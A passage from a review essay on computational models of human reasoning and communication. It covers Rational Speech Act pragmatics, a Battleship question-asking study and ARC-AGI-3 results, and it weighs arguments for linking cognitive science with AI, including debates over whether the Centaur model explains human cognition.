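L₁(object | word) ∝ S(word | object) × P(object)

In the standard example, a listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". The speaker could have used "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". With equal priors, no costs and α = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

| Object | True words, with the literal listener's chance of picking this object | Chance that the speaker says "blue" | Pragmatic listener's probability after "blue" |
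|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" 1/2, "square" 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | "blue" 1/2, "circle" 1 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | "green" 1, "square" 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The word "blue" is equally true of the first two objects. The listener leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available. The same reasoning explains why "some of the students passed" suggests that some failed, since the speaker could have said "all". If the listener expects a more careful speaker, the preference for the square grows, reaching about 89% at α = 4. A prior that made the circle twice as likely as each of the other objects to come up in conversation would reverse the preference, with the listener favouring the circle by 57% to 43%.

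In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) tested the model with sets of three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. They recruited 745 people online and used one answer from each. To test the speaker part of the model, 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object. Another 263 heard a word such as "blue" and divided 100 points among the objects it might refer to. The remaining 276 bet on the object after learning only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. These bets measured how much each object stood out, and the researchers used them as the prior instead of assuming that the objects were equally likely.

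The speaker model's predictions correlated with people's average bets at 0.98. For listeners, the correlation was 0.99, but this includes easy cases in which a word fitted only one object or did not fit an object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87, which is still high. The measured prior alone cannot explain it, because the prior had almost no relation to what listeners chose. Fitting α to the listeners' answers cannot explain it either, because Frank and Goodman had set α to 1.

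RSA can cover more than picking out objects, because speakers have goals besides being informative. Ho and Griffiths cite extensions in which the listener also infers the speaker's goal. For example, someone who exclaims that a kettle cost a thousand dollars probably wants to express annoyance at the price, and someone who calls a friend's poem "not bad" may be trying to be kind.

### Agreeing on new names

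The words in these experiments have fixed meanings, but people who work together for longer often invent their own. Researchers usually study this with a repeated reference game, in which one person describes the same unfamiliar shapes over several rounds so that a partner can pick them out. In a well-known version from 1986, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs found that speakers used about 41 words per shape in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. A description such as "the person ice skating, except with two arms in front" might become "the ice skater".

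Robert Hawkins and colleagues explained this with an extension of RSA in *From partners to populations* (2023). In their model, people are unsure what words mean to their current partner. They start with general expectations about speakers of the language and update them whenever the partner understands or misunderstands. As they grow more confident, they can safely use shorter descriptions. They go back to longer descriptions with a new partner, but names that have worked with several partners gradually become part of what they expect from everyone. Smith, Goodman and Frank had earlier used one model for both adults who invent terms in conversation and children who learn unfamiliar words, in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents* (2013).

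When two people do a practical job together, a good name often stands for a whole procedure. In cooking, for example, a word like "sauté" replaces a series of separate steps (*PACE*, 2024). In *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (2021), McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues observed such names developing in 49 pairs of people who built block towers online. The "Architect" could see a scene with two towers of four blocks each, and typed instructions of up to 100 characters. The "Builder" could not see the scene or reply, and placed blocks on a grid. There were three different towers, and every combination of two appeared four times, making 12 trials.

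Pairs were accurate from the beginning, with the equivalent of about one block out of place, and they improved. The Architects sent fewer messages and used fewer words as the trials went on. They used words like "block" and "horizontal" less often and words like "shape" and "C" more often, because they had begun to refer to whole towers. Different pairs settled on different names, so their vocabularies were less alike at the end than at the beginning.

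McCarthy and colleagues modelled this by combining program induction with RSA. At first, the model's only instructions are to place a horizontal block, place a vertical block, or move left or right by some distance. After each trial, it evaluates whether to add a frequently used sequence to its library as a single new instruction. The prior favours small libraries, and the likelihood favours libraries that allow short descriptions of the towers seen so far. A tower is a good candidate for a name because each one appears in eight of the 12 trials, while each pair of towers appears in only four.

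The Architect then has to decide whether to use a short name that the Builder may not understand. In slightly simplified form, the model scores each possible description like this:

score = (1 − c) × sum of log P(Builder understands the step) − c × number of steps

A higher c means the Architect cares more about being brief. Suppose that c = 0.1 and that describing a tower block by block takes eight steps, each of which the Builder is sure to understand. This description scores −0.8. A one-step name for the tower scores −0.1 plus 0.9 times the logarithm of its chance of being understood, so the name is the better choice once that chance is above 46%.

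This account explains why names appear only after some practice and why they usually refer to towers. It explains less about how two people reach agreement, because the researchers gave the Architect and the Builder the same library and assumed both learned at the same rate. A real Builder may not have noticed the pattern the Architect has just named. Typed instructions also leave out much of what people do when they are in the same room. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies physical assembly, where people can use both speech and gesture.

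In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva and colleagues (2022) studied instructions for more abstract procedures. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. One person solved a puzzle and explained the rule in words. Another person, who had not seen the examples, tried to produce the right grid from the explanation. The resulting collection, LARC, contains a working explanation for 88% of the puzzles.

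The researchers compared the explanations with computer programs. The explanations drew on many more basic concepts than the programming languages designed for these puzzles. They also included material that a computer could not execute, such as clarifications and ways for readers to check their understanding. The model of block building covers only the executable part of such an explanation. A warning about a likely mistake makes a message longer without adding a building step, so nothing in the model favors including one.

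### Asking useful questions

A person who lacks information can also ask for it. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies how people do this, using a cooperative version of the game Battleship. A "Captain" has to find four ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question to a "Spotter", who can see the ships. The Captain can take up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 questions. The researchers recorded 126 games played by 42 people.

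They measured how useful a question is by how much it should reduce the Captain's uncertainty:

expected information = H(ε + (1 − 2ε) × p) − H(ε)

Here p is the Captain's probability that the true answer is yes, and ε is the chance that the Spotter gives the wrong answer, which the researchers set at 10%. H(x) measures, in bits, how uncertain a yes-or-no answer is when yes has probability x. H(x) is 1 when x is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. A question equally likely to get a yes or a no provides 0.53 bits of information on average, the maximum with such a Spotter. A question with a 10% chance of a yes provides 0.21 bits.

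The researchers also built a Captain that combines a language model with explicit calculations. It generates many possible arrangements of the ships and gives more weight to those that agree with the answers so far. The language model suggests several questions in plain English and translates each one into a short program. The Captain runs each program on the possible arrangements to estimate how often the answer would be yes, then picks the question with the highest expected information. It shoots at the square most likely to contain a ship. Before each turn, it checks whether asking a question would improve its next shot enough to justify the delay. An earlier paper, *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), had proposed that people might think of questions in a similar way, by generating a few and keeping the most informative one.

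The table compares people with some of the automated Captains. The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship squares found, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Captain | Questions per game | Bits per question | Shots per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.35 | 28.3 | 0.615 |
| Program that asks nothing and shoots at the likeliest square | 0 | – | 28.8 | 0.614 |
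| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 22.8 | 0.716 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a small language model | 14.9 | 0.24 | 30.4 | 0.367 |
| Llama 4 Scout with the explicit calculations | 15.0 | 0.49 | 21.0 | 0.764 |

In this game, players gained most from using the answers well. People asked eight questions per game and still did no better than a program that asked none but calculated the probability of a ship for every square, which nobody can do in their head. The questions probably helped people, since pairs who asked more tended to score higher, although more motivated players might both ask more and aim better. Choosing better questions alone raised Llama 4 Scout's score only from 0.367 to 0.393, while choosing better shots alone raised it to 0.685.

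The improved Llama 4 Scout beat the human players in 82% of simulated matches and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of the cost of running GPT-5. This is impressive engineering, but it is not evidence that people play this way. Grand and colleagues say that people don't ask the most informative questions or use everything they have learned.

People did better at answering. The researchers collected 931 questions from the human games and gave them to 15 language models. Some questions made sense only in context, such as "Should I keep firing up?" People answered 92% of these correctly, almost the same as for simple questions. GPT-4o, answering directly, fell from 73% on simple questions to 60% on those that needed context. When the models could write a program to work out the answer, the best reached 90% on the questions that needed context. These models date from 2025, and the two-point gap with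 people is small enough that newer ones may have closed it.

### Vocabulary, recursion and individual differences

Most RSA models need a list of everything the speaker could have said. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, Collins, Wong and colleagues consider this an obstacle to explaining real conversation, where people can say almost anything and invent new words. The list also affects the predictions. If a modeller leaves "circle" out of the example with the three objects, a speaker who means the blue circle can only say "blue", while one who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square". The model then predicts that a listener who hears "blue" will pick the circle with a probability of two thirds, whereas with the full list the square was the better guess.

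*Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) keeps the structure of a probabilistic model of how people answer questions, but uses language models to supply some of the parts that a researcher would normally write by hand. The combined models predicted people's answers as well as the handwritten one or better. The language models were good at suggesting alternative answers and at estimating how useful an answer would be for a given goal. They were less reliable at judging whether a sentence was literally true, which the literal listener does at the start of every RSA calculation.

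The automated Battleship Captain solves part of the same problem, since its language model can propose any yes-or-no question. But it takes each answer literally, apart from allowing for mistakes. Grand and colleagues suggest adding RSA so that the Captain can also consider why the Spotter gave a particular answer. Collins and colleagues find that two general methods for combining language models with structured reasoning also lack, so far, the rich reasoning about other minds that people use in conversation.

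Another difficulty is that recursion adds computation. The pragmatic listener in the example reasons about a speaker who reasons about a literal listener, and a modeller could keep adding speakers and listeners, each reasoning about the one before. Each round requires recalculating the probability of each word for each object. The example has only 12 combinations, but a thousand sentences and a thousand meanings make a million. Extra rounds change little in this example. The probability of the blue square rises from 0.60 to 0.64 after a second round and 0.65 after a third, and never exceeds two thirds.

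Stopping early is therefore reasonable for simple references, though it could fail in a negotiation or a bluff, where each side tries to stay one step ahead. Having a language model suggest a few likely sentences reduces the computation in each round, but someone still has to decide how many rounds to run. Collins and colleagues suggest that people keep the reasoning manageable by assuming that their partner's memory and effort are also limited, and by thinking only about what matters in the situation. Computation is a problem for the food-truck model too, even without recursion. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that perfect planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, and present their model as an account at Marr's computational level.

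It is also hard to tell from these experiments how any one person reasons. The researchers compared their models of mazes, food trucks and words with people's average answers, and very different groups can have the same average. In the example, RSA predicts that listeners give the blue square 60%. The average would also be 60% if one listener in five were certain of the square and the other four treated "blue" as completely ambiguous, but none of them would be reasoning as the model describes. Frank and Goodman could not check for this because they used only one answer per person. To check, researchers would need many answers from each participant, as in the four-in-a-row study, where the model was fitted to each player separately.

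People can differ widely in how they act. In Battleship, some asked most of their questions before shooting, while others alternated between the two. A language model doesn't automatically account for such differences, since the alternatives it suggests reflect what people in general might say. The model by Hawkins and colleagues learns what words mean to a particular partner. Grand and colleagues propose a similar approach for Battleship. Their Captain assumed that every Spotter gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, but it could instead estimate each Spotter's reliability during the game and put less trust in one whose earlier answers turned out to be wrong.

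## Why pursue the science of the mind and better AI together?

Psychologists who study how people infer goals from movements and engineers who build AI assistants can work independently. But in the early 1980s, Herbert Simon, who had helped write the Logic Theorist, thought AI should both take over some of people's thinking and simulate people to show how they work. According to *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), the productive ties between AI and psychology broke around the turn of the millennium. Researchers who want to restore these ties rely mainly on four arguments.

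### People show that it is possible

The first argument starts from what people can do. Someone can pick up a new game or concept from a few examples, so a system that learns this way is possible, and studying people may reveal how it works. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues turned this into a challenge. They asked AI researchers to tackle tasks such as recognising handwritten characters or playing the video game Frostbite with as little training data as people need. They also named some ingredients that they thought would help:

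- seeing objects and agents instead of raw features
- building causal models instead of only recognising patterns
- recombining existing knowledge without retraining
- learning how to learn, so that each new task does not start from scratch

In *Ingredients of intelligence*, their reply to commentators, they reported disagreement over whether these abilities are innate and whether they require symbols.

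People can learn from little data, so such learning is possible, but it doesn't follow that engineers can copy it or that copying it is the only way to build capable AI.

For several years, the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus suggested that AI needed something more human. People solve one in about 30 seconds, but the winner of a 2020 contest used brute-force search and solved only about 20% of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that training ever larger language models on more data barely helped. Scores began to rise in late 2024, when developers got models to reason at length before answering.

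### Progress without a theory of people

The foundation's newest test consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules, the controls and the goal themselves. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored under 1%.

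By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), but this result also required an adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

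OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and does not mention a theory of human thinking. The models owe a great deal to human reasoning because they learned from text that people wrote, but their developers did not first have to work out how that reasoning happens. This refutes the claim that highly capable AI requires a human-like design.

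It also weakens ARC Prize's narrower expectation that AI would need many more actions than people even in games it could solve. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The challenge from Lake and colleagues remains partly open, because it concerned all the data a system learns from. Astra needed little experience of each new game, but it had already been through an enormous amount of training. Some of that training may closely resemble the test. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on its earlier puzzles, the model used the standard colour codes although the prompt did not include them, which suggests that its training data contained many such puzzles. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make its games unlike one another and unlike existing games. A fair comparison with people would also have to count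 what they bring to a new game from years of experience and from evolution, and nobody knows how to do that.

Astra's notes resemble some of the recommended ingredients. The model recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand that it invented during play. Marcus, who had long campaigned for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The notes suggest that such representations are useful, but the model came to use them through training, which is evidence that engineers need not build them in by hand. Marcus acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the system works or how robust this ability is.

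None of this makes Astra a theory of people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a study of human performance on the earlier puzzles, which found that the puzzles that were hard for people were not generally the ones that were hard for AI systems, so the two were probably solving them in different ways. Some researchers nevertheless see the success of AI as a reason to bring the fields together, with ideas going from AI to the study of the mind. *The New Associationism* (2026), for example, examines what deep learning would imply about human learning if it were a good model of it.

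### Writing the theory as a program

The second argument is that turning a theory into a program reveals gaps that are easy to miss in a verbal description, because readers fill in missing steps without noticing, which a computer cannot do. Wendy Lehnert made this argument in a late-1970s book that van Rooij and colleagues quote. Lehnert asked what experiment could explain how people answer a question as simple as "What's your name?" and proposed writing a program to see where it breaks down.

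Writing their four-in-a-row model as a program forced van Opheusden and colleagues to choose a rule for when players stop looking ahead, a detail that a verbal theory can leave out. The danger is that the program would have run just as well with the wrong rule, and the choice affected their estimates of how far ahead players look.

A working program therefore shows only one way people might do something. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of sorting a list. One method repeatedly swaps neighbouring items and another inserts each item into its place, but both produce the same sorted list. They add that theorists can find some gaps in a theory without running a program. A proof that the theory requires more computation than any brain could manage is as good a reason to revise it as a program that crashes.

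Another weakness is that researchers often choose the problem as well as the program. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* warns theorists against "setting your own homework", which means building a toy problem to show off a favourite theory. Large amounts of rich experience can change how a system learns, so the best solution to a toy problem may not be best at scale. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) reviews evidence that people also behave differently in more natural settings.

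I would have the same worry about a planning model that works in a maze with seven obstacles. Engineering partly addresses this worry, because a household robot has to work in homes that the theorist did not design. The robot's failures can reveal what the theory is missing, although it may succeed by using engineering shortcuts that people do not use.

### What a partner needs to understand

The third argument concerns AI that works with people. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, set out three requirements for what they call a thought partner:

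- The machine understands the person, including their goals, their limited time and memory, and their beliefs, even false ones.
- The person understands the machine, because it acts and communicates in ways that people can readily interpret.
- Both have an accurate, shared picture of the world or the task.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a museum visit for Monday, not knowing that the museum closes on Mondays. An assistant that books Tuesday without saying why has its facts right but has overlooked the user's false belief, and the user can't tell whether the change was deliberate or a mistake. A good partner would explain that the museum is closed on Mondays.

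The results on ARC-AGI-3 don't refute this argument, because a model plays those games alone. They even show that a model can perform well without mutual understanding with people. Astra scored highest when it could reuse reasoning that ARC Prize could not see, and its visible notes contained entries such as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". Hidden reasoning and shorthand aren't a problem when a model plays alone, but a human teammate would need an explanation.

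The argument is weakest where it moves from the requirements to a design. Collins and colleagues want engineers to build explicit models of the person and the world, using ideas such as inverse planning, RSA and resource rationality. They argue that AI trained on human text and feedback can mimic human behaviour without reliably reasoning about other minds. That judgment dates from 2024, and OpenAI reports that Astra is substantially better at understanding what users intend. A trained system might meet all three requirements without anyone specifying a model of the user. The requirements are therefore a strong reason to study how people understand their partners, if only to test whether an AI does so, but a weaker reason to build AI in any particular way.

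Collins and colleagues also want a partner that suits people, which they distinguish from one that resembles people. They caution that a machine that seems too human can lead people to rely on it too much, and that others could misuse models of people.

### Cooperating safely

The fourth argument is that building machines that can work safely alongside people requires a formal account of human cooperation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, recommended $150,000 on this basis for a project by Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT. According to the abstract in the institute's *Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation* (2023), teammates with the same goal can often reach it in several ways. If they cannot plan centrally or communicate freely, they may choose incompatible ways, which can injure people and damage property. The project would study how people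 coordinate with unfamiliar partners and build formal models of that ability.

For example, a robot and a worker may meet head-on in a narrow warehouse aisle. They can pass if both keep right or both keep left. A robot that picks a side at random blocks the worker half the time. If 90% of workers keep right, a robot that models this habit can keep right too and block only 10% of them. But in a warehouse where 90% keep left, the same robot would block 90% if it still kept right, which is worse than guessing. A model of people can thus make a machine safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it fits the people the machine meets. The abstract therefore calls for teamwork that is robust as well as efficient.

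A warehouse manager could also paint arrows on the floor and fit the robot with a sensor that stops it before a collision, neither of which requires a theory of cooperation. The case for such a theory is stronger where partners, skills and goals keep changing, because nobody can write rules for every situation in advance. But the abstract describes a research plan and offers no evidence that, even in those settings, formal models prevent more accidents than simpler safeguards do.

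### Is building a human-like mind intractable?

Van Rooij and colleagues object to any attempt to build human-like minds. They argue that learning from data to behave like a person is intractable, meaning the resources required grow explosively as situations become more complex.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about which behaviours people show in which situations and can use any learning method. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that meets a very low standard:

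P(the program's behaviour is one that people might show) ≥ chance + ε(n)

Here n measures the complexity of the situation, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. If people might show two of eight possible behaviours, a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof uses a problem that an earlier theorem had shown to be intractable. Someone receives samples of inputs and outputs and must tell which of two cases holds. Either a short, fast program predicts the output perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and one of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would point to the first case,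 and repeated failure to find one would point to the second. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future will be a "decoy" that looks human but differs from people in a vast number of situations. They also reject "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof begins with data about human behaviour, but its contradiction requires a method that can learn from any data a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour is far more structured than arbitrary data of that kind. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The same proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard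 collection, although they do. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit that behaviour, as the design of some neural networks suits natural images. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable.

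This reply defeats the proof as an argument about human minds, because the theorem rules out a method that works on every kind of data, and nobody needs one. The theorem lets Dr. Ingenia use any method, so if it did apply to human behaviour, it would also count against psychologists who hope to recover a complete model of the mind from behavioural data. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 does not settle the matter, because the proof concerns matching what people do, and Astra won by using about half as many actions as people did.

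The sorting example supports the criticism of makeism, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues want cognitive scientists to use AI as a source of concepts and proofs. A researcher would describe a mental ability as a computational problem, check whether a brain could solve it in a realistic time, and revise the theory if not. Ho and colleagues' account of simplified mazes is a good one to test this way, since their procedure takes more work than it saves. Researchers would still use simulations to show how something could work.

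### Human errors in a useful assistant

The two aims can also conflict when people make mistakes. A good model of a child who thinks that 52 − 17 is 45 must answer 45, but a tutoring program should give the correct answer, 35. The tutor needs the child's faulty procedure to predict what the child will write next, and the correct procedure to teach from. Engineers can reconcile the aims by keeping the model of the person separate from the part of the system that works out the correct answer. This is harder in a single network trained to imitate people, because the same training can teach it both the right answers and the common errors.

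Psychologists and engineers also need different degrees of accuracy. A four-in-a-row coach might warn a player whenever the chance of overlooking a threat is above 10%. If one theory predicts a 30% chance and another predicts 35%, psychologists have a reason to run more experiments, but the coach would give the warning either way.

The coach has to identify which moves are mistakes. A careless player wants a warning and one who is experimenting does not, but the softmax rule cannot distinguish between them. To treat the two differently, the engineer needs to know why each chose the move, which the psychologist also wants to explain.

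## Does predicting what people do explain how they think?

The neural network that Zhu and colleagues trained on matrix games predicted people's choices accurately but did not explain them. Binz, Akata and colleagues aimed for similar accuracy across 160 psychology experiments with a single model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Centaur predicted choices better than nearly all the specialised theories they compared it with, and cognitive scientists have argued since then about what that proves.

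### How Centaur works

The researchers first built Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They wrote out each person's session in plain English, including the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, which key they pressed and what happened. One transcript might describe two slot machines, B and C, and record that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got nothing.

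They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on this collection. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only added components equal to 0.15% of the model's size. Llama was originally trained to predict the next piece of text, but the fine-tuning was based only on its errors in predicting the participants' responses. It took about five days on one graphics processor.

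The measure of success was the average of this score over all choices:

score = −log(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

A perfect predictor scores 0, and random guessing between two options scores 0.69, so lower is better. The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the collection:

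| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Among the experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model, Centaur did better in all but one. The cover-story test used the two-step task, in which people pick one of two spaceships, land on a planet and ask an alien for treasure. Each spaceship usually, but not always, flies to one particular planet. The researchers trained Centaur on the spaceship version and tested it on a version with magic carpets instead.

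These comparisons favour Centaur somewhat. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to each person and then predict that same person's later choices. Here, the specialised models had to predict the choices of new people with one set of parameters, while Centaur could pick up each person's habits from the transcript. The logic test may also have been less new to Centaur than it sounds, because it came from a study by Jansen and colleagues, and the training data included a grammar test by Jansen and colleagues.

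Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same collection. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur at predicting new participants' behaviour in familiar experiments. On 18 new experiments, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen beat a 14-billion-parameter language model with no training on psychology experiments. Fine-tuning therefore seems to help much more with familiar experiments than with new ones.

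### Does it use a shortcut?

A person's past choices can help a lot to predict their next one. Suppose a participant presses the same key as on the previous trial 80% of the time. A rule that always gives the previous key a probability of 80% scores 0.50, much better than guessing, even though it contains no information about the task.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur relied heavily on patterns in people's past choices. On some tasks, it outperformed specialised models even when they removed the task and left only the choices. On other tasks, it did poorly once they removed the choice history.

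Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. When they deleted everything except the choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks. It beat those models on all four when Liu and Ding deleted only the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. They took the last result as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions.

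The false instruction is a weak test, because Centaur's task is to predict what the participant will do. The transcript still showed that the participant wasn't pressing J every time, so a psychologist reading it would have ignored the instruction too. The result with bare choices is more worrying, although Centaur did significantly better with the full transcript in every comparison. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about these findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no reply by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the outlet that four tasks could not refute the whole approach, but that the burden of proof had shifted.

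Oh and Gobet have since provided some of that proof, though for their smaller models and not for Centaur itself. They removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments in stages and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (guessing score − score with altered transcript) / (guessing score − score with full transcript)

| What the transcript contained | Share kept |
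|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the full instructions | 84% |
| Real choices, but vague descriptions such as "some points" | −12% |
| Only the choices and the available keys | −26% |

A negative share means the models did worse than random guessing. They therefore relied on what participants saw and what happened to them, not only on past choices. But the models had never seen such vague transcripts in training, so part of the drop may be due to unfamiliar wording. A fairer test would compare them with a model trained from the start on choices alone.

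Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of past trials. Shuffling barely changed the predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects, since those judgments are independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer. Overall, a shortcut probably explains much of the success on a few tasks, but not across the whole collection of tasks.

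### Letting the model make the choices

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. In a prediction test, the model sees the person's real history before every trial. When it generates behaviour, it continues from its own earlier choices, so its mistakes can build up. If a person changes machines when the payouts change, the invented 80% rule is wrong on that trial but right on most others, so it gets a good prediction score. But when the rule is used to generate all the choices, the payouts have no effect on them.

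Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself in three experiments. In a slot-machine task that tests whether people explore more when they have more turns left, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In the two-step task, it reproduced the range of human strategies, from repeating choices that had just earned a reward to working out where each spaceship led.

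Namazova and colleagues got worse results in the same slot-machine task. Centaur did not respond to the number of remaining turns as people do, and its choices did not improve over the turns in the same way. The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things, and players can earn similar totals through different patterns of choices.

In another test, one machine paid out on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and the odds swapped halfway through. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the machine that had paid out more before the swap. Llama without fine-tuning adapted better, even though it was worse at predicting individual choices. This test used a simulated learner for comparison, not people. The third test, a card-sorting task from outside the training data, changed the sorting rule without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, sticking to old rules and losing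 track of correct ones.

These results matter if researchers use such a model to try out an experiment before recruiting participants, as Binz and colleagues suggest, or to stand in for users while training an assistant. Both uses require the model to generate behaviour that resembles people's, and a good prediction score doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Is an accurate predictor a theory?

Some critics would not accept Centaur as a theory even if it passed all these tests. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, the parts and steps that produce behaviour. A theory also rules things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn to predict people who did if someone trained it on their data. And if Centaur's predictions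 had failed, nobody could say which idea about the mind was wrong, because the fault could lie in the data, the fine-tuning or any of 70 billion parameters.

This is a good objection to treating the method as a theory. It is less convincing against the trained model, which makes definite predictions that can turn out wrong, as the card-sorting test showed. The trained model also seems specific to people. In one simulation by Binz and colleagues, Centaur predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial agent in economic games, and it was right 64% of the time for people and 35% for the agent.

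Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur lacks basic human limits and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. For example, people can hold about three or four items in mind at once, while Centaur can look back over a transcript of thousands of words.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to put a number on this gap. Their framework, LAPITHS, scores a model's plausibility as an account of cognition from 0 to 1. For Centaur on the two-step task, the calculation was:

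0.5 × structure (0.17) + 0.25 × generality (0.37) + 0.25 × match to behaviour (0.96) = 0.42

The structure score is low because Centaur met only one of their four requirements, which was to keep information available between the first choice and the reward. They say it does not update its values after each reward, calculate where each spaceship is likely to lead, or have a human-like memory limit. These requirements come from the standard theory of how people do the task, so the score measures agreement with that theory. They also judged Centaur by its design and did not search its internal activity for an equivalent calculation.

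Their experiment is weaker than their argument. They gave five general-purpose language models information about the two-step task and got scores between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. They concluded that Centaur's fit was unremarkable. But the information listed which aliens would give treasure on each trial, which neither the participants nor Centaur knew in advance. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld it from two of the models, the scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing.

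Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did. In reply, Da Pelo and colleagues had three language models write out activity levels for 14 brain regions, and two of the models reached correlations above 0.9 with real scans. This reply has a similar problem, because the instructions included an example of a typical pattern, which the models may have copied. Orr and colleagues make the better objection that fitting a separate statistical model for each brain region and participant can show that Centaur contains information about the task, but not that it processes the information as a brain does.

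Da Pelo and colleagues' main point, that two systems can make the same choices in different ways, doesn't depend on these experiments. Binz and colleagues might not disagree, since they describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. That is more cautious than the title of their institute's announcement, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

### From predictions to models people can read

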